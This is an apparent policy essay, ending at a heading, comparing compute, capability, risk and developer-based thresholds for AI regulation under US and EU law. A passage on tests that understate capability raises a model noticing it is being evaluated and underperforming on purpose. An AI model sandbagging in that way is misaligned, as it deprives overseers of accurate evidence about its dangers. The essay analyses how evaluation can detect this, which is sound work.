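A threshold used only as a first filter has to separate the leading models from the rest, which defenders can do without knowing exactly where danger begins. Transformer replied to critics that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether the number is 10^26 or twice that, as long as it stays close to the most advanced models. Hooker's objection is much stronger against a number that legislators set once and never update.

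### Small models that can do harm

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it did something trivial, without considering whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

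Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model. He asked for regulation based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26. The blogger thezvi, in *newsom vetoes sb 1047*, attacked regulating uses instead. He argued that once a company has built a powerful system unsafely, rules about what people may do with it can't be enforced.

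*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives the examples that Newsom did not. The title refers to the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it. Gupta and Reddie, both at the University of California, Berkeley, point out that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on cheap, modest hardware. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to recognise equipment on American and allied warships.

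Some invented figures show how far below the thresholds an image-recognition model can be. Suppose that one forward pass over an image takes 30 billion operations, that the backward pass takes twice as many, and that the developer trains the model on a million images, showing it each one 300 times:

3 × (30 × 10^9) × 10^6 × 300 = 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is about 370,000 times higher than this model's training compute. A threshold low enough to cover the model would also cover an enormous number of harmless ones.

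Small models can therefore be weapons, and no workable compute threshold will cover them. The laws now in force were never meant to cover them either; they regulate companies that develop general-purpose models. A Californian safety law would not govern a foreign army's targeting software, whatever criterion the law used. The engrossed Illinois bill, for example, addresses catastrophes such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

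Another example from Gupta and Reddie is closer to Newsom's concern, because it involves a specialised system with a civilian purpose and a possible catastrophic misuse. Researchers showed that AI software designed for discovering medicines could readily propose thousands of potentially lethal chemicals. It is less clear how much the software adds to the danger, because someone would still have to make and use the chemicals. Gupta and Reddie warn against confusing a model's knowledge of hazardous subjects with an ability to help someone through the practical work.

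### Separate thresholds for specialised fields

Defenders of thresholds can answer that a specialised field should have its own, lower threshold. Executive Order 14110 did this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general one. Biological models typically need less compute than language models, so a single threshold for both would miss almost all the biological ones.

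Hooker doubts that 10^23 was the right number. By the time she wrote, the model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded that threshold about sixfold and many others were within a factor of ten of the threshold, yet none seemed decidedly riskier than earlier biological models. The threshold was also easy to avoid, because it applied only if biological sequences were the main part of the training data. Galactica-120B and a Llama model adapted for work on proteins had biological abilities, but neither was likely to count as a biological model under the order.

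A hypothetical model trained with 10^25 operations, 40% of them on biological sequences, would have used 4 × 10^24 operations on biology, 40 times the special threshold. It would still be exempt, because the general threshold of 10^26 would apply. A legislator could close this loophole by counting the operations used on biological data whatever their share of the total, but that would not show that 10^23 was the right threshold.

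Hooker's main objection to having many thresholds is that a regulator must justify and revise each one. But a single threshold is unfair to models that serve many languages. They need more compute to reach the same quality in each language, so they may exceed the threshold without being better than an English-only model at anything dangerous.

The newer laws have not replaced the revoked order's separate threshold for biology models. The American state laws cover only broadly trained models, and the EU's 10^25 presumption applies only to general-purpose ones. A model specialized purely in biology could fall outside all of these laws, however much compute its developer used. Separate thresholds are a reasonable answer to Newsom's objection in principle, but the current laws do not use them.

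### A threshold that moves

Hooker thinks fixed thresholds work for quantities that hardly change from year to year, such as the birth weight below which a baby gets extra care. Model performance changes quickly, so she recommends a relative threshold. Regulators would rank the year's models and examine roughly the top 5 to 10%. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises as incomes rise.

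The ranking would use an index of several measures, which could include compute, a measure of general quality, and tests for the particular risks a government says it is worried about. Regulators could compare biological models with other biological models and general-purpose models with each other. Hooker also wants governments to agree on exactly how to count operations, which the EU has since partly done.

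Her plan would give new government testing bodies a predictable supply of models to practise on. It would also have covered models already in use in 2024, when no deployed model met the American threshold. But with a fixed percentage, a regulator would examine the same share of models each year, whether none or half of them are dangerous. The number of models to examine also depends on what counts as a separate model. If each of the 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face counted, the top 5% would be 4,000 models.

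Developers would also lose predictability, because a company can calculate its compute before training but cannot know how its model will rank against models that competitors have not released yet. And if the index includes tests for biological risk, someone has to run them on every model to rank it, which brings back much of the testing that a first filter is supposed to avoid.

Heim and Koessler's position is closer to Hooker's than the dispute suggests. They call the argument over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided" because they see the two as complements, and they want more research on combining compute with capability tests and numbers of users. They and Hooker still disagree, mostly about whether compute alone is good enough for the first step.

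### How a threshold distributes power

Gupta and Reddie's other argument is about who benefits when governments count compute. It starts from the problem that officials worry about what people will do with AI but can't easily observe intentions or uses, though they can count chips and operations. Biden's order cited chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers as its justification but selected models by compute.

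Once a compute threshold divides models into regulated and unregulated ones, institutions begin to treat the regulated models as the dangerous ones, in effect using a proxy for risk as its definition. Only a few firms can afford to train models above the threshold, so governments now mostly study risk in models those firms own. Assessors need the firms' cooperation and often have to work through interfaces the firms control. This gives the firms influence over what evidence exists, which risks seem important and how much oversight seems feasible.

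Gupta and Reddie think people in poorer countries lose most from measuring danger by scale. Governments in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America import AI surveillance tools that don't need a large language model, and can use them to police people heavily or suppress dissent. A compute threshold draws attention away from these tools by focusing it on the largest models.

The criticism that laws have turned compute from a proxy for danger into its definition fits some laws better than others. Under the EU AI Act, exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can designate models below it. The Illinois bill defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage. Gupta and Reddie may be right that officials neglect small models in practice, but the text of these laws does not require them to.

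The point about access is true but applies to more than compute thresholds. A company controls access to its private models whatever trigger the law uses, and a law based on capability would need at least as much testing. Gupta and Reddie propose that an independent public body continuously test systems on specific dangerous tasks and revise compute thresholds based on the results. They acknowledge that this could favour whoever has privileged access to the testing facilities. A law could require developers to admit outside assessors whether or not it used a compute threshold.

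Defenders also reply that a high threshold protects small organisations. Gupta and Reddie argue that large firms can absorb the costs of reports and secure facilities while smaller laboratories often cannot, but a laboratory whose training runs stay below 10^26 operations does not have those duties under the American state laws. The defenders have the better argument on compliance costs, but their reply does not address influence, because an exempt laboratory may also have no say in how to test the covered models. The reply also does not help where a government uses compute to decide who may buy chips, because a small buyer can then face a limit on its computing before it has trained anything.

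### The AI Diffusion Framework

The US Commerce Department tried to set limits of that kind in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued on 15 January 2025. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the framework sorted countries into 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones, including China, and a middle tier of all the others. It also introduced the first American export controls on model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy of a model.

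Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes the caps on countries in the middle tier. One organisation could import up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips without a licence. Organisations without American vetting could buy up to 50,000 per country in total, or 100,000 if their government reached an agreement with the United States. These caps limit hardware, not the total compute used to train a model, although Gupta and Reddie note that the framework also used training compute as its main test for which models' weights to restrict.

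The framework never took practical effect because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. It did not argue that the dangers that prompted the rule were smaller than the previous administration had thought.

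Gupta and Reddie attribute this to setting a number without clearly defining the harm it addresses. Nobody had specified in testable terms what the limits were supposed to prevent, so nobody had to produce evidence about it before dropping them. The debate turned to industry and diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie call the harm "underspecified", which is more accurate than saying there was none. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule on national security and foreign policy grounds, and *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) lists military uses, weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance among the misuses it was meant to prevent. But the list doesn't show why a country should be allowed 50,000 chips rather than 30,000 or 100,000.

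Later events support the claim that security limits can turn into bargaining. In December 2025 the administration allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. A draft rule in early 2026 would have required foreign owners of the largest clusters, those with 200,000 or more of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, to invest in American AI infrastructure. That investment would not have reduced any security risk the clusters posed. The government withdrew the draft in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

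The case is weaker as evidence about why the framework failed. The new administration was discarding its predecessor's AI policies in general. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 even sooner, although that order specified the dangers it was meant to address. The administration did not abandon security controls either, since it issued new guidance on Chinese chips the day it dropped the framework.

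It did not abandon compute as a measure either. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, in a rule that also restricts remote access to chips in foreign data centres, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers need a licence if a data centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at about 750 H100s. The limit at least has a more specific purpose, to stop companies from renting abroad the chips they may not buy.

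### What evidence would test these claims

Part of the disagreement is about values. No experiment can determine how many missed dangers are acceptable to spare small developers, or whether governments should give more attention to possible catastrophes than to surveillance that is already happening. But researchers could test several of the claims.

| Claim | Who makes it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
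| Small, specialised models can be as dangerous as large ones | Newsom | Evaluate specialised models below the line on the same dangerous tasks as the leading general models |
| No new danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 | Hooker | Plot results on dangerous tasks against training compute and look for a change near the line |
| A separate biology line selects riskier models | Defenders of separate lines | Compare biological models above and below 10^23 from the same year |
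| Large developers shape what governments treat as risk | Gupta and Reddie | Trace which organisations proposed the tests that regulators adopt, under laws with and without compute thresholds |
| A vaguely defined harm makes a threshold unstable | Gupta and Reddie | Compare how long thresholds last, and what reasons officials give for changing them, where the law does and does not define the harm |

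Newsom's claim matters most for a first filter, and testing it would be expensive. In the invented example of 1,000 models a year, 980 were below the compute threshold. Suppose that eight of those were dangerous and a regulator evaluated 300 of the 980 at random. The chance of missing all eight would be about 5%, because each has roughly a 69% chance of escaping the sample:

(680 ÷ 980)^8 ≈ 0.05

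At $500,000 per evaluation, the regulator would spend $150 million, and even if the evaluations found no dangerous models, there could still be eight. It could learn more for the same money by choosing models from fields where a small system could plausibly do great harm, such as biology, chemistry and hacking.

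## The case for triggering on capability or estimated risk

Governments could also select models by what they can do in tests (a capability threshold) or by how much harm people expect them to cause (a risk threshold). In principle, either would cover a dangerous small model that a compute threshold misses and exempt a harmless large one. Several leading AI developers already use capability thresholds in their safety policies, and the EU and the US government have adopted their own versions. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether it crosses the threshold.

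### How a capability threshold works

To set a capability threshold, a developer or regulator names a harmful ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, chooses tests for it, and decides what result crosses the threshold. It also decides in advance which safeguards must be in place before anyone continues developing or deploying a model that crosses it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threshold of this kind for cyberattacks. The test is TLO, a simulated company network where an AI agent must carry out a 32-step attack, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A model crosses the threshold if it completes the whole attack in any attempt. Its developer would then need stronger safeguards, which might include checking customers' identities, monitoring how they use the model and protecting it against theft.

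No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, averaged 16 steps but never finished in ten attempts. Two models from April did finish, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

A developer may release a model if it is below the capability threshold, or if it is above the threshold and the safeguards are adequate. An outsider checking compliance therefore has to examine both the capability test and the safeguards.

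Even a good test of a model leaves out part of the risk, such as how many people want to misuse it.

### Using estimated risk to set the level

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

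*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using limits on acceptable risk to set capability thresholds. Regulators or companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and the developer would compare its test results with it.

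An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose a government will accept an added chance of 1 in 10,000 per year that someone carries out a mass-casualty biological attack with a model's help. Analysts believe that ten groups seriously attempt one each year, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The model may then add at most:

(1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 10 = 1 in 100,000 per attempt

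Each group's chance of success could rise from 1 in a million to 11 in a million, so the capability threshold would be an elevenfold increase. But if there are really 100 such groups, the threshold would be only a twofold increase. Nobody knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten, and that uncertainty alone is enough to make this difference.

Koessler and her co-authors see several advantages in starting from risk. A company can measure cyber and biological risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, and so avoid being strict about one and lax about the other. It also has to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, when it is less tempted to accept whatever risk it has found. They found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, without estimating how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict.

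### Why risk estimates should not decide alone

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. There have been few incidents, and past data would not reveal the worst outcomes anyway because they are rare. The information needed to estimate risk is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might attack.

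A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to underestimate its risk, and the estimates are so uncertain that it can do this without saying anything obviously false. One remedy is to divide the estimate among several outside assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much the model helps with planning, and another how much it helps with obtaining materials. None of them would know which answer would put the total over the limit.

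Even a perfect risk estimate would not settle how much risk to accept. Across industries and countries, regulators' limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. Judging an AI model's risk also requires deciding what to compare the model with. If each company counts only the risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models, they can all justify behaving recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

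Anterola and colleagues show how uncertain the figures are when someone does attempt the calculation. They estimate harm from cyberattacks with a simple product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

After subtracting the harm that would happen without AI, they find that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. This figure scales with their estimate of existing cybercrime damage, which is $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the added harm could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion a year. They acknowledge that they chose many of the other inputs themselves, and they assumed that AI gives defenders no help.

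They compare the $68 billion result with $1 billion, the damage threshold for a catastrophic incident under the American state laws. To get below that, a developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release gives them. But the states' threshold applies to a single incident, whereas most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes such as phishing. The calculation gives some reason to think that public release is much riskier than internal use, but a regulator could not use it to judge whether a particular set of safeguards was enough.

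Koessler and colleagues still want to use compute to select models for scrutiny, so anyone who wants to use capability instead at that first step needs a further argument.

### Developers that apply their own thresholds

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out the level of risk they would consider intolerable. Most have done so by naming dangerous abilities. The table summarizes the thresholds of three leading developers as of July 2026, when Anterola and colleagues compared them.

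| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyber, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of security flaws |
| OpenAI | Cyber, Critical | Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
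| Anthropic | Cyber | No threshold |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, High | Give novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering or synthesis without human help |
| Google DeepMind | Biological and chemical | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
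| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Significantly help stronger groups, such as teams with expert backing, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 |

OpenAI's cyber thresholds came into use quickly. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, the first time it had done so for any model. In April it also classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, set up an access programme for vetted users and published an account of the test results. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. These classifications bring costs and unwelcome attention, so they are some evidence that a company will apply its own thresholds even when doing so goes against its immediate commercial interest.

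A test result triggers nothing if the company's policy has no threshold for it, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its policy's thresholds that February, after an earlier version of the policy had left the level undecided. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but its policy did not require any.

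Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and has had trouble applying both. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model had reached even the lower threshold. As a precaution, it has treated its leading models since Claude Opus 4 as having reached it. Anthropic also conceded that many models already gave significant help if the wording of the higher threshold was taken literally. It decided that Opus 4.7 had not reached that threshold, because a literal reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again judged that its model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one.

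Anthropic may well be right about the danger. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of then making and spreading the agent. A model that guaranteed a correct plan would raise the overall chance only from 0.5% to 1%. Models now score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge on which experts score about 22%, but in a trial of Mythos Preview, no plan was judged both much improved by the model and likely to work. Still, Anthropic wrote the threshold, tested the model and then decided that the threshold's wording did not mean what it appeared to mean. If a legal duty had depended on the result, a regulator could hardly have let the company decide how to interpret the threshold.

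Anterola and colleagues think agreeing on common minimum thresholds is feasible for cyberattacks but much harder for biological weapons. The companies' wording for the lower biological level is similar, but there is no test that covers a whole attack, that several organisations have validated and that models have not already mastered. For AI that speeds up AI research, they derive a common threshold from the companies' own wording: a model that causes progress to run at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Because confirming this takes at least three months, anyone waiting for the result would learn that a model had crossed the threshold too late to prepare for it.

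*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 of the policies in which companies set out their thresholds, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise.

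The scores measure companies' written commitments, not what they do, against a demanding standard that one of the paper's authors had helped propose. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the field's youth cannot fully explain the low scores. The wording also matters legally, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, and phrases like these make it unclear what would count as a violation.

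### When a government selects the models

Public authorities can also select models by capability. Capability is formally the main test in the EU, where passing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, those capabilities are to be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks.

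The Commission can also decide, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Because an equivalent impact is enough, the Commission could designate a model that is not among the most capable. It can also add benchmarks and indicators through secondary legislation, which would let it publish a capability test that developers could apply themselves.

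In the United States, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

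All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that was dangerous solely because it could help make a biological weapon.

The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". In DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies.

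The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, since an adversary who knew them could work out which attacks the government can detect. But Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that smaller companies and researchers cannot find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. A developer can calculate its training compute and compare it with a published number, but it has to ask an intelligence agency whether its model meets this threshold.

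The process may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that while the framework was being prepared, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's leading models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. She thinks companies probably cooperate because they would lose more by resisting.

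### Testing a model to find out whether to test it

The main objection to a capability trigger is that it is circular. If a law requires an assessment only for models with a dangerous ability, someone has to assess each model to find out whether the law applies. The trigger therefore works only if a competent assessor has access to the model before the law requires an assessment.

For example, under the American order, the government has to measure a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is covered, but developers are asked to give access to a model after it is covered. If a developer never approaches the government, its model may be above the threshold without either of them knowing. The EU has a similar problem with models below 10^25 operations. Until the Commission classifies such a model as carrying systemic risk, its provider has no duty to evaluate it for that risk, so the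 Commission and the scientific panel need evidence from other sources, such as published benchmarks or their own tests after release.

The large developers avoid the problem in their own policies because they already test their leading models and employ people who can run the tests. A law also has to work for companies that do neither. A small company that had accidentally built a dangerous model would be the least likely to have run the tests that would reveal the danger.

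Unlike a compute threshold, a capability trigger also cannot apply before training begins. Partial tests during training would help, but some abilities appear only after later training or once developers connect the model to other software.

The objection does not rule out capability triggers, because the test that decides whether a duty applies can be different from, and much cheaper than, the assessment that the duty requires. However, governments that adopt such a trigger have to pay to test some models that turn out not to be covered.

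### Tests that understate what a model can do

It is easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a simulated network, for example, might have succeeded with more time, better tools or more helpful instructions.

Increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on TLO by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes with 100 million tokens might finish with a billion, which a government's hackers could afford. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the threshold to specify the token budget.

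They are less careful about the number of attempts. For models that failed all ten, they list the chance of success as below 5%, but ten failures cannot establish that. A model with a true success rate of 20%, the rate they give for GPT-5.5, would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

To keep one lucky run from deciding the outcome, they also require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they name, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still be enough.

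A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do worse than it could. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 improved scores on biological protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Testers then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The published figures do not show whether it was worse at the task, the small samples produced a chance result, or the model underperformed because it noticed the test.

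Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what this means for thresholds. They treat the most dangerous ability that testers find as a lower limit on what the model can do. If tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is:

1 − e^(−r × d)

Here r is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far the model has gone past the threshold. With invented values of r = 0.5 and d = 1, testers have a 39% chance of noticing that the model has passed the threshold. The chance reaches 90% when the model is 4.6 units past the threshold, or about 1.2 units if the tests are four times as sensitive.

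The model is theoretical and greatly simplified, since it places all dangers on one scale and assumes that tests never raise a false alarm. But it is plausible that tests underestimate danger, which suggests that a developer should set its threshold some way below the level that worries it. Bova and colleagues recommend investing both in tests for abilities just beyond those of current models and in tests for much more severe ones, because a sudden jump could otherwise go unnoticed for a long time.

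### Putting a cheap test first

The best reply to the circularity objection is to test in two stages. Every developer would run a short automated test, and only models that scored high enough to raise concern would need a full evaluation. De Mooy suggests something similar for the United States. Officials could keep their detailed tests secret but publish a simple screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. She compares this with export controls on encryption, for which the government published the key lengths that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified.

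The invented example of 1,000 models a year illustrates the costs. In it, ten models are dangerous, but only five of those are among the 20 above the compute threshold. A full evaluation costs $500,000 and always finds the danger. Suppose also that a quick test costs $10,000, catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| Method | Full evaluations | Total cost | Dangerous models found |
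|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold only | 20 | $11 million | 5 |
| Quick test for every model | About 58 | About $39 million | 8 |
| Full evaluation above the compute threshold, quick test below it | About 73 | About $47 million | 9 |
| Full evaluation of every model | 1,000 | $500 million | 10 |

Adding the quick test to the compute threshold finds four more dangerous models for about $36 million, or $9 million each. If a regulator instead fully evaluated every smaller model, the cost would be $98 million per dangerous model found. Most of the extra money goes on full evaluations of harmless models that the quick test flagged, so a more precise test would reduce the cost considerably.

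The result depends on the assumption that the test catches 80% of dangerous models. The tests cheap enough to run on every model are the most likely to miss some, because short tests with small token budgets tend to understate what an agent can do. If the test caught only 40%, the combined method would find two more dangerous models than the compute threshold alone, at a cost of nearly $18 million for each additional model.

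Quick tests also go out of date. Leading models now score about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that several companies use, so the scores no longer show which models are more capable. A regulator would have to replace such tests regularly and keep some questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass or fail them.

A quick test is also a bigger burden on small developers than a compute count. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, training a model with 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, so a $10,000 test would add 14%. A government could run the test itself and charge nothing, but it would need staff and access to the models. Requiring the quick test only in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking would be cheaper.

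## The case for triggering on the developer or the use

Compute and capability thresholds both attach legal duties to a model. A law can instead attach them to the company that builds the model, or to a particular use of it. People who favour regulating the company argue that danger comes from everything it does, including its work on models it never releases. Those who favour regulating uses argue that the same model can be harmless in one use and harmful in another.

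### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for a developer-based trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Ball also wrote the Hyperdimensional article against compute thresholds. He later took a job at OpenAI, one of the companies a developer-based trigger would cover.

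Their sample law would cover any company or person that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or that plans to spend that much in the current year. The figure is only an illustration. They count between five and ten American firms at the frontier and want to avoid regulating start-ups.

Once the law covers a company, it can deal with all of the company's risky activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples that a rule about individual models would handle badly:

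- A developer guards a secret training method poorly, and a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models of its own.
- A developer fails to vet a new employee, who sabotages the internal systems that keep its work safe.
- A developer never releases a model but uses it to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the company's other software and staff.
- A developer has one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that does have that knowledge. The danger comes from using them together.

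Proponents of triggering on the developer compare AI companies with banks. American drug regulation applies mainly to each product, because a drug takes years to develop and a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Much financial regulation instead applies to the institution, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's product than a drug, since attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards and the developer has to keep responding.

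Regulating the company also means regulators don't have to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so requiring a report on each new one is likely to cause disputes about which models are new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running.

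Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to capability triggers. If a law covers developers only once they find a dangerous ability, they have a reason not to look for one. A company covered because of its spending would remain covered whether or not it looked.

### Disguising compute and disguising spending

A compute trigger depends on rules about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the same work twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning while customers use it. The European Commission's guidelines settle some of these questions, but American states could each settle them differently. A company whose model is near the threshold could also choose whichever answers kept the model below the threshold.

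A company could evade a spending trigger too, by splitting its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick, for example through tests in banking law of whether companies are under common control. They add that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be "particularly obvious".

They are probably right about subsidiaries, but a company can also reclassify its costs. Many AI developers have engineers who also work on other products, and data centres that serve both customers and researchers. Suppose a company spends $1.1 billion and reclassifies 10% of it as spending on ordinary cloud services. Its research spending falls to $990 million, and it is no longer covered. A company that spends $10 billion could not escape coverage this way. Spending is therefore harder to disguise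 than compute mainly for the largest companies, which also have the most trouble hiding their compute.

A dollar threshold also goes out of date as AI budgets grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need revision less often than a compute threshold because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models, and legislators without technical training can follow it more easily.

### The 500-million-dollar test

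The state laws use revenue, not research spending, and combine it with compute. Under California's SB 53, anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, some of the law's duties apply to every frontier developer, but most apply only to large ones, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois uses the same two steps.

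A company's revenue includes that of its affiliates. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines an affiliate as a person or company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. A large corporation therefore can't avoid the test by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary. A rich investor's revenue doesn't count toward a start-up's total unless the investor controls the start-up.

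Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, it can lag behind a fast-growing company. A developer with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, even if it had trained one of the world's most capable models in early 2027.

New York has replaced its original compute-based definition of a large developer with the same revenue test. The change excludes laboratories that spend heavily on training but sell little, which could have qualified under the original definition.

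Neither number in California's test rises automatically. The state's Department of Technology recommends each year whether the legislature should update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The report describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about risks for later policy. If that is the purpose, revenue is an odd test, because a company can learn a great deal about dangerous models before it sells anything.

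### Four invented developers

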